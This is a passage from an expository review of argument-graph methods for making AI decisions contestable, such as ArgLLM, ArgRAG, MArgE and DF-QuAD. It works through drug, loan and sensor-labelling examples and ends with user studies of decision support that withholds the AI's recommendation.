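Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim targets common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. They used seven models: Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also ran the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models, with ArgLLM at depth 1.

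| Claims | Model | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, model scores the claim | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| MedClaim | Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
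| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to chain-of-thought's, which is fair but slightly generous. Across all 22 pairings of model and dataset, chain-of-thought beat the ArgLLM version in the fifth column 17 times, and by about two points on average.

Two other comparisons in the results matter more to anyone who wants to rely on the arguments. Starting the claim at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, lowered accuracy in 21 of the 22 pairings, by nearly six points on average. Much of the verdict therefore rested on the model's initial confidence score for the claim. Asking the model for only a confidence score, without arguments, gave accuracy within half a point of the full system's on average, so the arguments added almost nothing to accuracy on these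 tests.

The arguments do give users something to challenge. In another of the paper's examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored an attacking argument at 0.9. When a user spotted the fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, the system gave the right verdict.

All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would write or score arguments. The results also depend on the wording of the prompts, which caused large differences in a pilot test.

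### Adding retrieved evidence and more models

ArgLLM takes its arguments from what the model learned in training, while *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes them from documents. It builds on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search engine finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer. In ArgRAG, instead of answering, the model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. These passages serve as the arguments. They and the claim all start with a score of 0.5, and a formula then adjusts the scores based on the support and contradictions the model marked.

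The language model therefore supplies no scores, and the verdict can't rest on its initial judgment of the claim. This didn't reduce accuracy. On PubHealth, a set of public health claims, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim reached an accuracy of 0.898. The same model scored 0.838 with no passages, 0.670 when it read the passages and answered in the usual way, and 0.647 when it also reasoned step by step. On RAGuard, which pairs claims by US presidential candidates with often misleading Reddit discussions, the figures in the same order were 0.804, 0.725, 0.716 and 0.719. The model seems to handle contradictory passages better when it judges them one link at a time than when it reads them all at once. With the older GPT-3.5, ArgRAG's gain over using no passages on PubHealth was only about one percentage point.

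Because every passage gets the same starting score, a clinical trial counts for no more than a forum post until a user changes the scores. Zhu and colleagues tried using the search engine's relevance scores instead, but accuracy fell. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system prompts the model directly for an answer, and the user gets a verdict without a graph.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses arguments written by models, but gets them from several models. Three small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about the claim and, optionally, about each of those arguments. The system combines the arguments into one graph, and a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, scores each for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity. In one example, it gave two apparently invented arguments a score of 0.05, so they hardly affected the result.

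On the three datasets from the ArgLLM experiments, the best version of MArgE scored 0.837, 0.804 and 0.733. GPT-4o mini alone scored 0.802, 0.794 and 0.760, so the small models' arguments raised the score on general claims and lowered it on medical ones, where those models have less knowledge. Here too, the claim's own score mattered most. Letting GPT-4o mini set it added about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice.

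### What "faithful by construction" covers

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from graphs like these as "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues compare them to a decision tree, whose rules explain its output because the tree uses nothing else to compute it. This is right for the step from arguments to verdict, because no hidden factor can affect the result at that step.

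It doesn't hold for the steps before that. Suppose the model behind the drug recommender has learned from its training data that doctors usually order X. It writes a strong argument for X and a weak objection, and scores them at 0.9 and 0.3. The calculation is correct and the graph records it accurately, but neither shows the habit that produced both arguments, so the problem with written reasoning has only moved to an earlier stage.

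When a tester changes a decisive fact and reruns the case, the result can therefore depend on where the tester makes the change. If the tester changes a score in the finished graph and repeats only the calculation, the formula alone determines the new verdict. If the tester changes the patient's record and reruns everything, the model writes new arguments, which may still lead to the old verdict. Only the second test provides evidence about the model. Testers should also repeat it, because ArgLLM generates its arguments with some randomness and may produce a different graph for the same claim.

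The gap matters most for arguments that the model left out and for scores that come without reasons, since neither gives the doctor anything to look up. When an argument is on the screen, the doctor can look up the kidney reading whatever led the model to mention it, just as a judge can assess a lawyer's point without knowing why the lawyer chose it.

Researchers have several partial remedies. For example, Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking each argument to its source text. Dejl and colleagues do something similar in ArgEval, a system that draws treatment options for brain tumours from clinical guidelines and links each option to the sections that mention it. Readers can use these links to catch invented evidence, but not to confirm that the model picked its passages fairly.

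Another remedy, used in MArgE, is to score the arguments with something other than the model that wrote them. Developers could also have several models score each argument and show the user where the scores differ. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text may well overlook the same flaws.

People can also set the scores. A doctor who gives an argument 0.4 can at least be asked why. But Freedman and colleagues expect people to rate the same argument very differently, and a doctor may not have time to rate every node. It makes sense to start with the score of the claim itself, since it affected the results so much in both ArgLLM and MArgE. A hospital could fix that score at 0.5, or require anyone who sets it differently to give a reason.

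### Errors in the graph and how to spot them

The language model can get the graph wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to see than others.

| Error | In the drug case | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | The model overlooks the kidney reading | Nothing in the graph reveals it; someone has to compare the graph with the record, or with a graph from another model |
| Invented evidence | An argument cites a kidney problem that the patient doesn't have | The source link is absent, or leads to a passage with different content |
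| Wrong link | The model marks the normal kidney test as an attack on the recommendation | The link makes no sense when read out as a sentence, and raising the argument's score moves the verdict the wrong way |
| Duplicate | The same line of the guideline appears twice in different words | Two arguments lead back to one passage, and the claim is stronger than the evidence warrants |

Duplicate arguments can inflate the strength of a case. Under DF-QuAD, two supporting arguments of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75, even if they make the same point. MArgE has an option to merge arguments with similar meanings, but using it lowered accuracy by less than a point in tests by Ng and colleagues. Either the duplicates did little harm in those tests, or merging also removed some distinct arguments that only looked alike.

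Links can be missing as well as wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that ArgLLM doesn't look for relations among the arguments it generates. If the attacking argument refutes the supporting one, the formula still treats them as two separate considerations about the claim. ArgRAG does look for such relations, but its results then vary more with the wording of the prompt. It also treats each passage as a single argument, so a passage with two contradictory arguments, such as one that recommends X and then warns against it for kidney patients, would get one label and one score.

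Accuracy figures like those above won't reveal such errors, because they measure verdicts, and a system can reach the right verdict from a bad graph. A hospital should therefore check the graphs from a sample of cases against the patients' records, including cases where the recommendation was correct. It is most important to look for missing arguments, since a doctor who sees only the graph has no way to notice them.

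### Whether a good chatbot makes the graph unnecessary

A doctor can type "her kidneys are weak" into a chatbot and get a revised recommendation within seconds, so this machinery may seem pointless. The objection has become stronger as chatbots have improved. A chatbot can handle open questions, while ArgLLM and ArgRAG only classify claims as true or false, and it is usually faster. GPT-4o, the strongest model that Freedman and colleagues tested, was also slightly more accurate when asked directly than when used with a graph.

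But a chatbot may change its answer for some reason other than the one the doctor gave. It might have responded to a confident tone, and it might change its answer just as readily after a worthless objection. Dejl and colleagues list plain language models as open to challenge in individual cases, but they qualify that rating because the mechanism is opaque. In an argument graph, the effect of an objection is visible. The kidney reading attacks the recommendation, and people can see how far the recommendation's score falls. A bad objection with a score of 0.05 changes almost nothing.

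Results from Ng and colleagues suggest that the outcome of a free exchange can depend heavily on who is arguing. They had two small models debate claims in ordinary text, one defending the correct answer and the other opposing it, with GPT-4o mini as judge. When Llama defended the correct answer on TruthfulClaim and Phi opposed it, the judge was right more than 82 per cent of the time. When the models swapped sides, accuracy fell to 68 per cent, or to 59 per cent if Phi also spoke first. The correct answers were the same in every case, so the judge was responding partly to the debaters' skill. That is a concern for a doctor who is right but argues badly. Still, both debaters were models, and a stronger judge might be harder to sway.

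A chat is also a poor record. The colleague who takes over the night shift can reread forty messages and still may not be able to tell which ones the current recommendation depends on. This hardly matters for a quick question that only one person needs answered, and the chatbot is the better tool there. The graph is worth the extra effort when someone else has to check the decision later, or when a valid objection has to count even if it is badly worded.

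*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web version of ArgLLM in which people can edit the graph directly or type into a chat window, and the system turns what they type into new attacks and supports. Users get the convenience of conversation, while the formula still determines the decision. However, this extra step is another point at which the language model can make a wrong link, so the doctor who types a sentence about kidneys should check where it ended up in the graph.

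## Calculating what a challenge changes

Dung's three labels suit the drug case, where one sound contraindication is enough to rule out the drug. A loan decision is usually less clear-cut, because the bank has reasons both to lend and to refuse, and a good reply may weaken a reason without defeating it. An applicant who replies needs to know how much her reply changes the bank's assessment, and whether that is enough to change the decision.

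### Weighted argument graphs and the DF-QuAD rule

A *weighted argument graph* is an argument graph in which every argument starts with a *base score* from 0 to 1, which measures how good the argument is on its own. A formula then calculates each argument's *strength*, its final number after accounting for its attackers and supporters. Researchers call this graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) and write it as $\langle \mathcal{A},\mathcal{R}^-,\mathcal{R}^+,\tau\rangle$, where the symbols stand for the arguments, the attacks, the supports, and the function $\tau$ that assigns the base scores.

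ArgLLM and ArgEval use a formula called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues presented it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016). They wanted software to help people compare options in messy decision problems. DF-QuAD removes the sudden jumps that an earlier formula could produce in the result. Researchers still use it, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (November 2026) restates it.

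The rule has three steps:

1. Start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. Their strength is their base score.
2. For the next argument up, combine its attackers into one total. Take the amount by which each attacker falls short of 1, multiply these amounts together, and subtract the product from 1. Do the same for the supporters. With no attackers or no supporters, that total is 0.
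3. Compare the totals. If the attack total is larger, reduce the base score by a fraction equal to the difference. If the support total is larger, close that fraction of the gap between the base score and 1. If they are equal, leave the base score alone.

In symbols, for an argument with base score $v_0$, attackers of strength $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and supporters of strength $s_1,\dots,s_m$:

$$
v_a = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i),\qquad v_s = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-s_j)
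$$

$$
\sigma=\begin{cases} v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a\ge v_s\\ v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_a<v_s\end{cases}
$$

### The loan, before and after a reply

The bank refused an applicant under its rules because of her career break. Suppose the bank weighs reasons instead. The claim "grant the loan" starts with a score of 0.5. "She took a career break" attacks it with a score of 0.8, and "she has a steady income" supports it with 0.6. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the claim falls to $0.5-0.5\times0.2=0.40$. The bank grants a loan only if the claim scores above 0.5, so it refuses.

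She replies that the break was parental leave. The bank's system gives this reply a score of 0.7 and treats it as an attack on the career-break argument, whose score drops to $0.8-0.8\times0.7=0.24$. The support is now stronger than the career-break argument by 0.36, so the claim rises to $0.5+0.5\times0.36=0.68$ and she gets the loan.

All of this depends on the 0.7. Here is the same reply with other scores:

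| Score of "it was parental leave" | Career-break argument | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.80 | 0.40 | Refused |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.48 | Refused |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refused |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 | Granted |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.68 | Granted |
| 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.74 | Granted |

The reply has to reduce the strength of the career-break argument to below 0.6, the strength of the steady-income argument, so it needs a score above $1-0.6/0.8=0.25$. Few people could defend giving the reply 0.3 rather than 0.2, yet the loan depends on that choice. The language model, loan officer or software default that sets the score therefore effectively determines the outcome. With a score of 0.2, the reply still raises the claim from 0.40 to 0.48, so the system has taken it into account even though the applicant is refused the loan.

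The cut-off matters in the same way. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited true-or-false claims, and they did not tune it. A cautious bank could set it at 0.7 and refuse her even after her good reply.

### Why answering one of two similar objections achieves little

Suppose the bank's system raises two objections, "she took a career break" and "there is a gap in her employment history", and scores each at 0.9. Both make the same point, but DF-QuAD combines them into an attack of $1-0.1\times0.1=0.99$. If the applicant's challenge halves the strength of the first to 0.45, the attack is still $1-0.55\times0.1=0.945$. With her steady income at 0.6, the claim's score rises only from 0.305 to about 0.33.

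If the system had made the point only once, halving that objection would have brought the claim to 0.575 and won her the loan. With two objections, halving both brings the claim only to 0.45, and she would have to push each one below about 0.37 to succeed. To the applicant, the system appears to accept her evidence and then disregard it.

In the extreme case, a reply has no effect. Rago, Čyras and Toni point out in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one attacker of strength 1 brings the attack total to 1, however strong the other attackers are. Rebutting any of the others then leaves the claim's strength unchanged.

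ArgLLM, with its single attacker and supporter per argument, mostly escapes this problem, but Dejl and colleagues allow any number in ArgEval.

Another common formula, *quadratic energy*, subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' to get $E$. It then moves the base score a fraction $E^2/(1+E^2)$ of the way towards 1 if $E$ is positive, or towards 0 if $E$ is negative. Halving the strength of one of the two objections now raises the claim from 0.205 to 0.32, five times the rise under DF-QuAD. But the duplicate also does more damage: a single objection at 0.9 leaves the claim at 0.46, and repeating it lowers the claim by another 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 under DF-QuAD. DF-QuAD therefore limits both the harm from repetition and the benefit from rebuttal. With either formula, duplicates still need to be merged before the calculation starts.

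The choice of formula can also decide a case. In the original example, with one objection at 0.8, the parental-leave reply must score above 0.25 under DF-QuAD for the bank to grant the loan, but above 0.58 under quadratic energy. If the reply scored 0.5, the bank would grant the loan under DF-QuAD and refuse it under quadratic energy. A bank should therefore choose its formula before it sees the cases, and an auditor should ask when it did so.

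### Properties that make a challenge count

Researchers compare these formulas by the general properties they satisfy. Four of them matter most to someone with an objection.

| Property | What it requires | What the applicant sees if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Strengthening a point in her favour never lowers the claim, and strengthening a point against her never raises it | She sends a better document and her score drops |
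| Neutrality | An argument of strength 0 has no effect | The bank concedes that an objection is worthless, and it still counts against her |
| Directionality | An argument affects only what its arrows lead to, directly or through other arguments | A dispute about something unrelated changes her result |
| Stability | An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its base score | She and the bank agree on 0.2, and the calculation uses another number |

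Applying monotonicity requires knowing which arguments are in her favour. Freedman and colleagues count the attacks on the path from an argument to the claim. The argument supports the claim if the count is even and opposes it if the count is odd. "It was parental leave" attacks an argument that attacks the claim, so the count is two and the argument is in her favour. They proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of a supporting argument or adding a new one never lowers the claim's score.

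"Never lowers" is a weaker guarantee than "always raises", as the case of an attacker with strength 1 shows. Quadratic energy satisfies the stricter version, except for claims already at 0 or 1. Even then, the guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so a reply that moves the claim from 0.40 to 0.41 satisfies every property in the table.

The proof also assumes that each argument reaches the claim by a single path. Suppose the bank reasons that parental leave reduces earnings, so it lets the same reply also attack "she has a steady income". At 0.7, the reply cuts the income argument from 0.6 to 0.18 and the career-break argument from 0.8 to 0.24. The claim ends at 0.47, and no score for the reply can lift it above 0.5. In larger graphs with several paths, raising an argument's score can help a claim at first and then hurt it. A designer who wants the guarantee has to keep the graph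 a tree, or warn users where it isn't one.

When arguments form a loop, such as two that attack each other, the software can't calculate their strengths from the bottom up. It has to recalculate all the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing. On some graphs they never do, so the arguments have no defined strength.

### What would have to change for a different result

The applicant had a reply ready, but often people know only that a result looks wrong and want to know which part of the reasoning to dispute. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of this question. The *contestability problem* is how to change the weights on the links so that a claim has the strength someone wants it to have.

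A link weight is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies an argument's strength before that strength counts towards the next argument. It represents relevance, whereas the base score represents belief. If the applicant fully agrees that she took a break but denies that it has much to do with repaying a loan, she is disputing the link weight.

Their algorithm works by trial and correction:

1. Calculate the claim's strength with the current weights.
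2. Raise one link's weight by 0.00001, recalculate, and divide the change in the claim by the change in the weight. The result is the link's *gradient-based attribution*, a measure of how sensitive the claim is to that link. Do this for every link.
3. Move all the weights in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, with larger moves for links with larger attributions. Keep every weight between 0 and 1.
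4. Repeat until the claim is within 0.01 of the target, or stop after 1,000 rounds and try again from another starting point.

In the loan case before the applicant's reply, if both links have a weight of 1, the career-break link has an attribution of −0.4 and the income link has one of +0.3. The income link's weight is already at its maximum, so the only way to get the loan by changing weights is to reduce the career-break link's weight below 0.75. The applicant can therefore argue for a specific change, that the bank should give career breaks less than three quarters of their current weight.

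Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size and three formulas, including DF-QuAD. It always reached the target within four attempts, usually on the first, and the average run took less than 1.5 seconds. It also succeeded on denser graphs built like small neural networks, with up to 904 links, although the slowest group averaged 12.5 seconds. These results show that the search works when a solution exists, which was true in every test because the target was the midpoint between the lowest and highest strengths that the graph allowed.

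Outside such tests, changing the weights may not give a claim the desired strength. To find the highest strength that weights can produce, Yin and colleagues set every support to 1 and every attack to 0. For the lowest, they set the weights of whatever helps the claim to 0 and those of its attackers to 1. With the formulas they study, weights can produce any strength within this range, but none outside it. Before the applicant's reply, the range for the loan is 0.1 to 0.8. If the bank required 0.9, no change of weights could get her the loan, and she would need a new argument or a different base score.

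The paper's example appears to be a case of this. A film recommender rates a film at 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. But cutting the most influential link, from the acting to the film, lowers the rating only to 0.802. The other links matter less, so no choice of weights could take the rating much below 0.78. The user's disagreement is really with the film's base score, which the method doesn't change. It would be more useful for a system to report this than to keep searching for weights that produce 0.3.

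### Finding the smallest change

*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines changes to base scores instead of links, and their effect on a ranking instead of a single target. A *strength-change explanation* is a set of new base scores that would put the options in a desired order, such as "grant" above "refuse". The user specifies which scores may change, and the best explanation has the smallest total change.

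Small doesn't mean reasonable, however. Treat the 0.5 cut-off in the loan case as a fixed option to beat, and there are three ways to win by changing one score:

- lower "she took a career break" from 0.8 to just under 0.6, a change of 0.2;
- raise "she has a steady income" from 0.6 to just over 0.8, also a change of 0.2;
- raise the claim's own base score from 0.5 to just over 0.625, a change of 0.125.

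The third change is the smallest, so it counts as the best answer. It is also the only one that no evidence could justify, because it means the bank has decided in advance to favor her. Designers should exclude the claim's own score from the scores that can be changed.

Some rankings cannot be reached, however large the change. This happens when no changeable argument has a path to the options in question. It also happens when two options have exactly the same attackers and supporters and their own scores are fixed, because any change that helps one also helps the other. For example, a patient could not reverse the order of two drugs by disputing symptoms if the graph connects both drugs to the same diagnoses in the same way.

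Kampik and colleagues tried a similar trial-and-correction search on random layered graphs with three or eight options at the top. The search succeeded in 0 to 3 per cent of cases when it could change only the bottom layer, 24 to 87 per cent when it could change only the middle layers, and 99 or 100 per cent when it could change everything. The failures are hard to interpret because the search can get stuck even when an answer exists. But if real systems behaved similarly, people who could dispute only the basic facts of their case would rarely be able to use this search to get a specific ranking.

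### Explaining one option against another

Someone who disputes a recommendation often has an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) therefore explain the gap between two options. They calculate how much an argument affects each and subtract one number from the other.

In a simplified medical example, a graph recommends an antiviral, with a strength of 0.36, over an antibiotic, with 0.24. Possible asthma counts against both drugs about equally, so it has almost no effect on the difference between them. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral's strength, but it is the symptom that most favours the antibiotic over the antiviral. A doctor who suspected that the antibiotic was the better choice would want to know this, but an explanation of the antiviral's strength alone would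 make the count look unimportant.

Three methods measure different aspects of an argument's effect on the result. Deleting the argument shows what the result would be without it. Changing its score slightly shows how sensitive the result is to a small error in that score. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the argument's contribution over all possible combinations of the other arguments, so that the contributions of all the arguments add up to their total effect.

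The same paper tests whether contrasts can expose bias. The researchers took records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and deliberately raised the risk labels of many African-American defendants. They trained a small network on the altered data. For one defendant rated medium risk, race had the least influence of eight factors on the "medium" score, but the most influence on why the network chose "medium" over "low". Across 141 such cases, using the contrast moved race up from an average rank of 5.16 to 2.62, where 1 is the most influential.

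This was a favourable test. The researchers had planted the bias and picked those 141 cases because changing the defendant's race changed the prediction from medium to low. An auditor who can make that change and rerun the case has already found the problem. The contrast is more useful when nobody yet knows which factor to suspect.

### Whether working backwards invites rationalisation

Apart from the contrasts, these methods start from the answer someone wants and search for numbers that produce it. A loan officer who wants to help a friend could do the same, then write a sentence to justify each number.

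The experiments give this worry some support. If every base score can be changed, a user can trivially reach any ranking by scoring the options in the desired order and setting everything else to zero, which throws away the evidence. The near-perfect success rate when all scores can be changed therefore doesn't show whether the new ranking is justified. The formula can't settle this either, because it treats a lowered score the same whether someone lowered it for a good reason or to get a particular result.

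But the same output can restrain people if they read it as a list of what they would have to believe to change the decision. A loan officer who learns that approving the loan requires a career break to count for less than 0.6 can ask whether it should. If the loan could be approved only by treating three missed repayments as irrelevant, the refusal is harder to overturn than it seemed. The method is useful for finding where a dispute should focus, but it is a bad way to choose the correction itself.

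The bank can take several precautions. It can allow changes only to scores on which the challenger has evidence, and require a reason for each change. It can have someone score the new evidence before anyone calculates its effect on the result. It can also try the proposed change on other cases, where a number picked to suit one applicant is likely to give odd results. Yin and colleagues propose a version of this last precaution for future research, in which one set of link weights must produce the desired results for several cases at once.

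Whether people would actually rationalise more with such tools is unknown. The tests used random graphs or altered data and involved no users.

### A data-governance system with a different formula

A system from October 2026 shows how much the details of the calculation affect a reviewer's power. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes the system, which was designed for companies that run heating and cooling equipment. Akhtar works at the database company MongoDB and Freeman at Trane Technologies, which makes such equipment. A large unit has hundreds of sensors with cryptic names, and somebody has to record what each one measures. If a mixed-air sensor is labeled as a discharge-air sensor, monitoring software can report normal mixing as a failed heating coil and send out a technician.

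Language-model agents gather manuals, earlier decisions and a glossary for the relevant model, then argue for and against each possible label. Every argument has a source and a base score. A *steward*, the employee responsible for the data, reviews the arguments, and the software recalculates the scores after each action. The software then selects the label with the highest score, and another component explains the choice but can't alter it. Nothing enters the company's catalogue before the review ends. Under the full proposal, clear cases would get a shorter review, and only verified decisions could serve as precedents.

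The steward has four options:

| Action | Effect on the calculation | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | A mark that the steward reviewed the argument |
| Reject | The argument drops out | The argument and the rejection |
| Modify | The edited version counts | The original text |
| Add | A new argument enters with a base score of 0.85 | The new argument |

The formula differs from DF-QuAD. Within each label's graph, every supporting argument attacks every challenging one and the reverse, so the graph is full of loops and the software recalculates ten times. In each round, an argument's new strength is

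$$
\mathrm{sig}\Big(\tau+0.3\sum \text{supporters}-0.3\sum \text{attackers}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{sig}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}
$$

A label's score, or margin, is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it.

The function sig turns 0 into 0.50 and 1 into 0.73, so an argument that nothing attacks or supports ends up with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. This breaks the stability property, because an isolated argument that a steward gives a base score of 0 still has a strength of 0.50. Lowering the base score of such an argument from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces its strength by only 0.14, from 0.69 to 0.55, while rejecting it removes the whole 0.69. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that this makes rejection a strong action compared with a modest change of score.

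Their invented warranty case shows how much a challenge can change the scores. The question is whether a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage caused a fault. "Sensor" leads by 0.907 to 0.839, partly because of an argument, with a base score of 0.80, that cites a service bulletin about sensor drift. The steward rejects that argument because the bulletin covers serial numbers 1000 to 1999 and this unit is number 2407. The steward also adds a technician's remark that replacing the sensor didn't clear the fault. "Sensor" then falls to −1.016 and "linkage" wins.

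Under the same formula, rejecting the bulletin alone would have lowered the score for "sensor" to about −0.04. Cutting the bulletin's base score from 0.80 to 0 would have lowered "sensor" only to about 0.65. The contest was close enough that either change would have altered the winner, but rejection moves the margin more than three times as far as cutting the base score to 0. Rejection was right here because the bulletin didn't apply. A steward who thinks an argument is relevant but overstated has no comparably effective way to express that.

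Adding the technician's remark alone would also have been enough. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) defines terms for identifying which of several edits produced a change. Each of the steward's two edits is *sufficient*, because it changes the winner without the other. The winner would not have changed without at least one of them. If an auditor later found that the technician's remark was wrong, they would know that the decision still stands, because the other edit is sufficient.

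The fixed base score of 0.85 for added arguments also gives the steward a lot of power, because it doesn't depend on the argument's quality and no agent's argument in the warranty case has a higher one. That may be acceptable for a trained employee whose name goes into the record, but it would be a poor rule for loan applicants. In the DF-QuAD example, any reply with a score of 0.85 raises the claim to 0.74, so even an irrelevant reply would win the loan if the system attached it to the career-break argument.

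The working demonstration handles one sensor out of 247 on an invented site. One agent, which sees only the sensor's name, favours the label "discharge air", and another finds in the manual that the sensor sits in the mixed-air section. The two labels start with nearly equal scores, 0.045 and 0.044. Rejecting the first agent's objection raises "mixed air" to 0.821, and adding an argument that cites the manual raises it to 1.758. The screen rescales the starting scores to 1.00 and 0.99, so a reviewer could easily think both labels have strong support when both have weak support.

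Akhtar and Freeman chose the warranty scores to illustrate the method and have not measured accuracy or how long reviews take. The winners in that case stay the same if the 0.3 in the formula becomes 0.2 or 0.4. They are more concerned that the formula counts repeated evidence as separate support. Two of the three arguments for a faulty sensor, the fault code and the replaced part, come from the same claim record.

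## Showing the arguments so that errors can be found

A correct calculation can still mislead people if the screen presents it badly, as the rescaled scores in the sensor demonstration could. Even when the arguments on the screen are the ones that produced the decision, designers have to choose which of them to show, in what form, and whether to show a recommendation at all.

### Whether to show a recommendation

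Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who give advice. Bluster says what you should do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. Most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller wants software that works like Prudence, and calls it *evaluative AI*.

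His main worry is that people fixate on a recommendation. The explanation that comes with it usually makes this worse, because it contains only reasons for the recommended option and against the others. A doctor who reads why drug X is right for a patient learns nothing about the case for another drug. She also has to judge both what the patient needs and whether the machine's reasoning is sound, and the usual explanation helps only with the second.

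Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. Of seven possible diagnoses, the software highlights the three that seem likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). She can do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding. The design follows research on how experts work. In one study that Miller cites, the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

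He recommends the approach for decisions that are fairly serious and infrequent, where the person has time to explore. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his design requires more effort from them.

An argument graph already contains points for and against, but the claim's final strength score works as a recommendation. A hospital following Miller would have to hide that score, at least until the doctor had formed a view, and give each rival drug its own graph.

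### Experiments without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The Brier score in the table measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

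| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The evaluative group did best overall and took no longer than the others. But the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the evaluative group would lose its advantage once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time, because most of the additional predictions the group rejected would then be correct.

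Hiding the prediction also didn't protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, but the differences were not statistically significant. The evaluative group had to press buttons to see the evidence, and only 57 of its 91 members did so in every round. Le and colleagues had shown some evidence from the start, which may partly explain their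 better result.

In both experiments, the "evidence" was a list of features, such as the age of a house or a person's university degree, with a weight for each. People could see which facts counted but not why, so we can learn little from either experiment about arguments that include reasons.

AI advice can also change how people decide without much change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI advice was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about the same in all five groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes. Knowing more about the task did not protect them from this effect, which was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and persisted when people could also explore other interpretations. Participants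 who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

If prescribing worked the same way, doctors who saw recommendations would make as many mistakes as before, but more of those mistakes would be prescribing a drug when they shouldn't have.

These participants were all lay people, and results with experts may differ. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 228 critical care physicians in which no form of AI advice significantly changed the quality of their decisions. An analysis of past cases had associated the model's recommendations with better outcomes than the original doctors' choices, so advice that looks better in past data may not improve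 doctors' decisions.

Withholding the recommendation seems to make people more independent of the machine. That is worth the extra time if the machine is often wrong or its errors are dangerous. For routine prescriptions with a reliable system, the evidence so far doesn't justify the extra time.

### Graphs and text compared

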